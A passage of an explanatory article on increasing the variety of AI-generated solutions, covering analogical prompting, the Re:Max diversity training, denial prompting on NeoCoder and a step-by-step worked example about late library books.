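*Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (Shen, Druckmann and Zou, 2026) uses two requests. In the first, the model lists the objects in a problem and how they relate, then finds another field with the same relations. In the second, it looks for an existing method in that field. For example, an implant that releases a cancer drug resembles an underground tank that leaks a chemical, since in both a fixed source releases something that spreads and thins out. This analogy leads to software for modelling groundwater pollution.

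The library's problem involves a lender, a borrower and something the borrower has little reason to return promptly. Supermarkets have the same problem with trolleys, and many solve it by requiring a coin that the shopper gets back when they return the trolley. A library could similarly charge a refundable deposit. This works by a different mechanism from a reminder, but it would exclude borrowers who can't spare the money.

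The researchers tested the method on 50 biomedical problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They compared it with a plain request and with a request to name another field and then seek a solution there, without building an analogy. Each approach produced 150 solutions per problem. The average Vendi score, the effective number of different solutions, was 5.81 for the plain request and 8.34 for naming a field. With analogies it was about 15.9, which is 173% higher than the plain request and 90% higher than naming a field.

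Embeddings may exaggerate this gain, since a solution from hydrology and one from seismology use different vocabularies even if they would do similar things for the patient. But when biomedical AI researchers compared 50 pairs of solutions, in 78% of their votes they judged the analogy-based solution more novel than the one produced by naming a field.

Raters also judged fewer of the analogy-based solutions reasonable, 67% against 86%. They barely agreed about which solutions were reasonable (a kappa of 0.155), so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

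Some of the distant ideas worked. In chess programs, the value of a piece depends on its square. Shen and colleagues applied the same idea to short chains of genetic material, where the effect of a pattern depends on its position, and improved a simple prediction model in 11 of 12 comparisons. They implemented one promising solution for each of four problems, so their results are weak evidence of how often an average solution would succeed.

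### Training for variety and quality together

Training methods that reward only correctness can make a model's solutions less varied. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B with three such methods on five kinds of problem. In 14 of the 15 combinations of method and problem type, two correct answers were less likely to differ after training. The model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 after one of the methods.

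Their remedy, Re:Max, stores one example of each correct solution the first time the model finds it. Training then returns to the stored examples and adds the penalty

$$L = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{c \in B} \frac{\ln \pi(e_c)}{|e_c|},$$

where $B$ is the set of solutions stored for a problem, $e_c$ is the stored example of solution $c$, and $|e_c|$ is its length in tokens. The penalty grows when the model becomes unlikely to write a stored example. Every solution counts equally, so one that the model found once gets as much practice as one it found a hundred times.

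Adding this replay to ordinary training improved both accuracy and diversity for models of three sizes, the largest with about 3 billion parameters. In tests on the smallest model, the replay methods also beat eight rival training methods on both measures, averaged over the five kinds of problem. So training can increase variety without reducing accuracy, at least where a program can recognise each correct solution. d'Aliberti and colleagues also cite Song and co-authors (2025) and Li and co-authors (2026), who instead change the reward to favour rare or diverse outcomes.

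Developers are also trying to let users or programs control variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model for quality and diversity with special tokens, each meant to produce a different kind of answer. *PRISM* (2026) similarly gives a model a controllable way to produce several kinds of correct answer, and reports that this preserves diversity through later training in mathematics and code. Adjusting a finished model has achieved less. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), two ways of altering a model's weights or internal activity reduced repetition in sentence- and paragraph-length answers by only 2.4% to 6.6%.

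No program can check a plan for late books, so training for this kind of request needs a judge of both quality and difference. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a method that trains for both, but its judge of variety is unreliable. A judge that counted a new channel as a new mechanism would teach a model to disguise variants of the same solution better, and one that ignored quality would reward weak solutions just for being different.

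### Banning what has already come up

Clearly telling an assistant to make each solution different helps it use its earlier options to avoid repeats. In Jangra and Muresan's study, such an instruction roughly doubled the diversity of a model's code.

*Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stricter version called denial prompting. GPT-4 solves a programming problem and lists the techniques it used, such as loops or recursion. The software picks one technique at random, forbids it, and asks for another solution. It repeats this up to five times, keeping the earlier bans in place. The resulting collection, NeoCoder, contains 199 easy contest problems, with 30 human solutions for each. The table shows GPT-4's results on NeoCoder.

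| Number of bans | Correct | Obeyed every ban | Techniques absent from the human solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.1% | 100% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 11.6% | 75.4% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 14.4% | 15.3% |

The bans did push GPT-4 towards unusual techniques, but most of the resulting programs were wrong. With four or more bans, none was both correct and obedient. A score that combines correctness, obedience and novelty was highest after a single ban. (Only 97 problems had five bans, so the rows don't cover quite the same problems.)

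These figures are mainly of historical interest because current models program far better than the GPT-4 of early 2024. The newer model in Jangra and Muresan's study also gained variety even when they counted only correct programs.

The choice of ban matters more for the librarian. Hou and colleagues, who reused NeoCoder in 2025, give an example that forbids for loops, then if statements, then while loops. A programmer can obey such bans and keep the same algorithm. Similarly, if the librarian bans texts, the assistant can suggest an email, and if the librarian bans electronic messages, it can suggest a printed slip. The instruction "Nothing that works by helping borrowers remember" excludes all three. Specific warnings also helped human designers more reliably than vague ones.

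Title revision and ReDNA also widened the range of solutions. Personas made solutions differ more between conversations but less within each one. In *Focus Gen* (Choi, Zou and colleagues, 2026), using separate personas also made images more varied, though still less varied than those from comparable groups of people.

### Leaving the user's solution out

If seeing the user's plan makes the assistant's options resemble it, the user can withhold the plan while the assistant generates ideas and bring it back for the comparison. Nobody appears to have tested this with a current assistant, but some indirect evidence supports it. Designers who never saw the peanut press used fewer of its features, and a single import line changed which algorithm most models chose.

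Shen and colleagues also removed hints from their research problems, which came from published papers and often suggested the solution. They had a model rewrite each problem to state only the goal, without mechanisms or methods, because they expected the hints to make the baseline answers even more alike. They gave every group the rewritten problems, so the experiment couldn't measure how much the rewriting helped.

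But hiding the plan means the user can't ban text messages, so the assistant may use up an option or two on them.

The more serious problem with withholding the librarian's plan is that the assistant loses clues about the library's constraints. The librarian may have chosen texting because the library has already paid for the service, nobody has time for extra work, or the lending software can't change due dates. An assistant that sees the plan can guess some of this. Without the plan, it may recommend automatic renewal to a library whose software can't do it.

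The user should therefore keep the reasons for the plan and leave out only the plan. "We have no staff time to spare" is a real constraint, but "It must reach people on their phones" just restates the plan to send a text message. The librarian can test each requirement by asking whether they would reject a good solution that didn't meet it. They would probably accept one that didn't involve phones.

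### The library request, step by step

The following procedure combines these methods. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and the replies are constructed.

**Stating the problem without the plan.** The librarian opens a new conversation, with any memory of earlier ones turned off, and writes: "Too many of our library's books come back late. Many of the late borrowers work until after we close. We have borrowers' postal addresses, email addresses and phone numbers, a small budget and two part-time staff. We can change our lending rules."

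**Listing mechanisms before solutions.** The next request is: "List up to eight ways to influence whether a book comes back on time, in a few words each. Each must work through a different cause. Include one that questions whether lateness is the real problem. Stop early if you run out." Short phrases give the assistant less text to copy in later ideas, and letting it stop early removes a reason to pad the list with strawmen.

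Suppose the assistant offers seven mechanisms: help borrowers remember, move the due date, bring the return point closer, collect books from homes, penalise lateness, remove the need to return anything, and shorten the wait for popular books. Home collection and a closer return point both spare the borrower a trip, so the librarian merges them. If most of the list had been reminders, the librarian would have banned reminders at this point and asked again.

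**Developing one option for each.** The librarian asks for about 100 words on each of the six, covering who does the work, what it costs, what could go wrong and the strongest honest argument for it. Equal length makes it harder for the assistant to give one idea a full plan and dismiss another in a single line. Naming the mechanism also helps, much as naming an algorithm got models to use it more often.

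The librarian now brings back the plan for a text reminder, writes it up in the same format as the other options, and adds it to the list without saying whose idea it is, in case the assistant favours its user's ideas. To check for variants, they ask which mechanism each option uses and whether it would help somebody who works past closing time.

| Mechanism | Option | Helps someone who works late? | Result |
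|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering | Printed slip in the book | No | Variant of the text message |
| Due date | Automatic renewal | Yes, unless someone has reserved the book | Alternative |
| Trip | Return boxes at stations | Yes | Alternative |
| Penalty | Suspension after one late return | No | Strawman |
| No return needed | E-books that expire | Yes, if they have a suitable device | Alternative |
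| Waiting time | More copies of popular books | No | Alternative if the real complaint is the queue |

The slip was a fair answer to a request that never mentioned texting, and only now does it count as a variant. The librarian can drop it or keep it as a cheap addition to the text message.

**Repairing strawmen.** The librarian asks about the suspension option, "What is the fairest version of this that a real library might adopt?" The assistant proposes suspension after the third overdue notice, which a library could reasonably choose. If the assistant can't produce such a version, the librarian should remove the option rather than ask for a replacement to keep the number at six.

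**Checking the facts that decide the choice.** The assistant doesn't know what a return box costs, whether the railway would allow one or how many late books have reservations. The library can check the reservations in its records in an afternoon. If most of the late books have none, automatic renewal might remove much of the problem before anyone sends a text.
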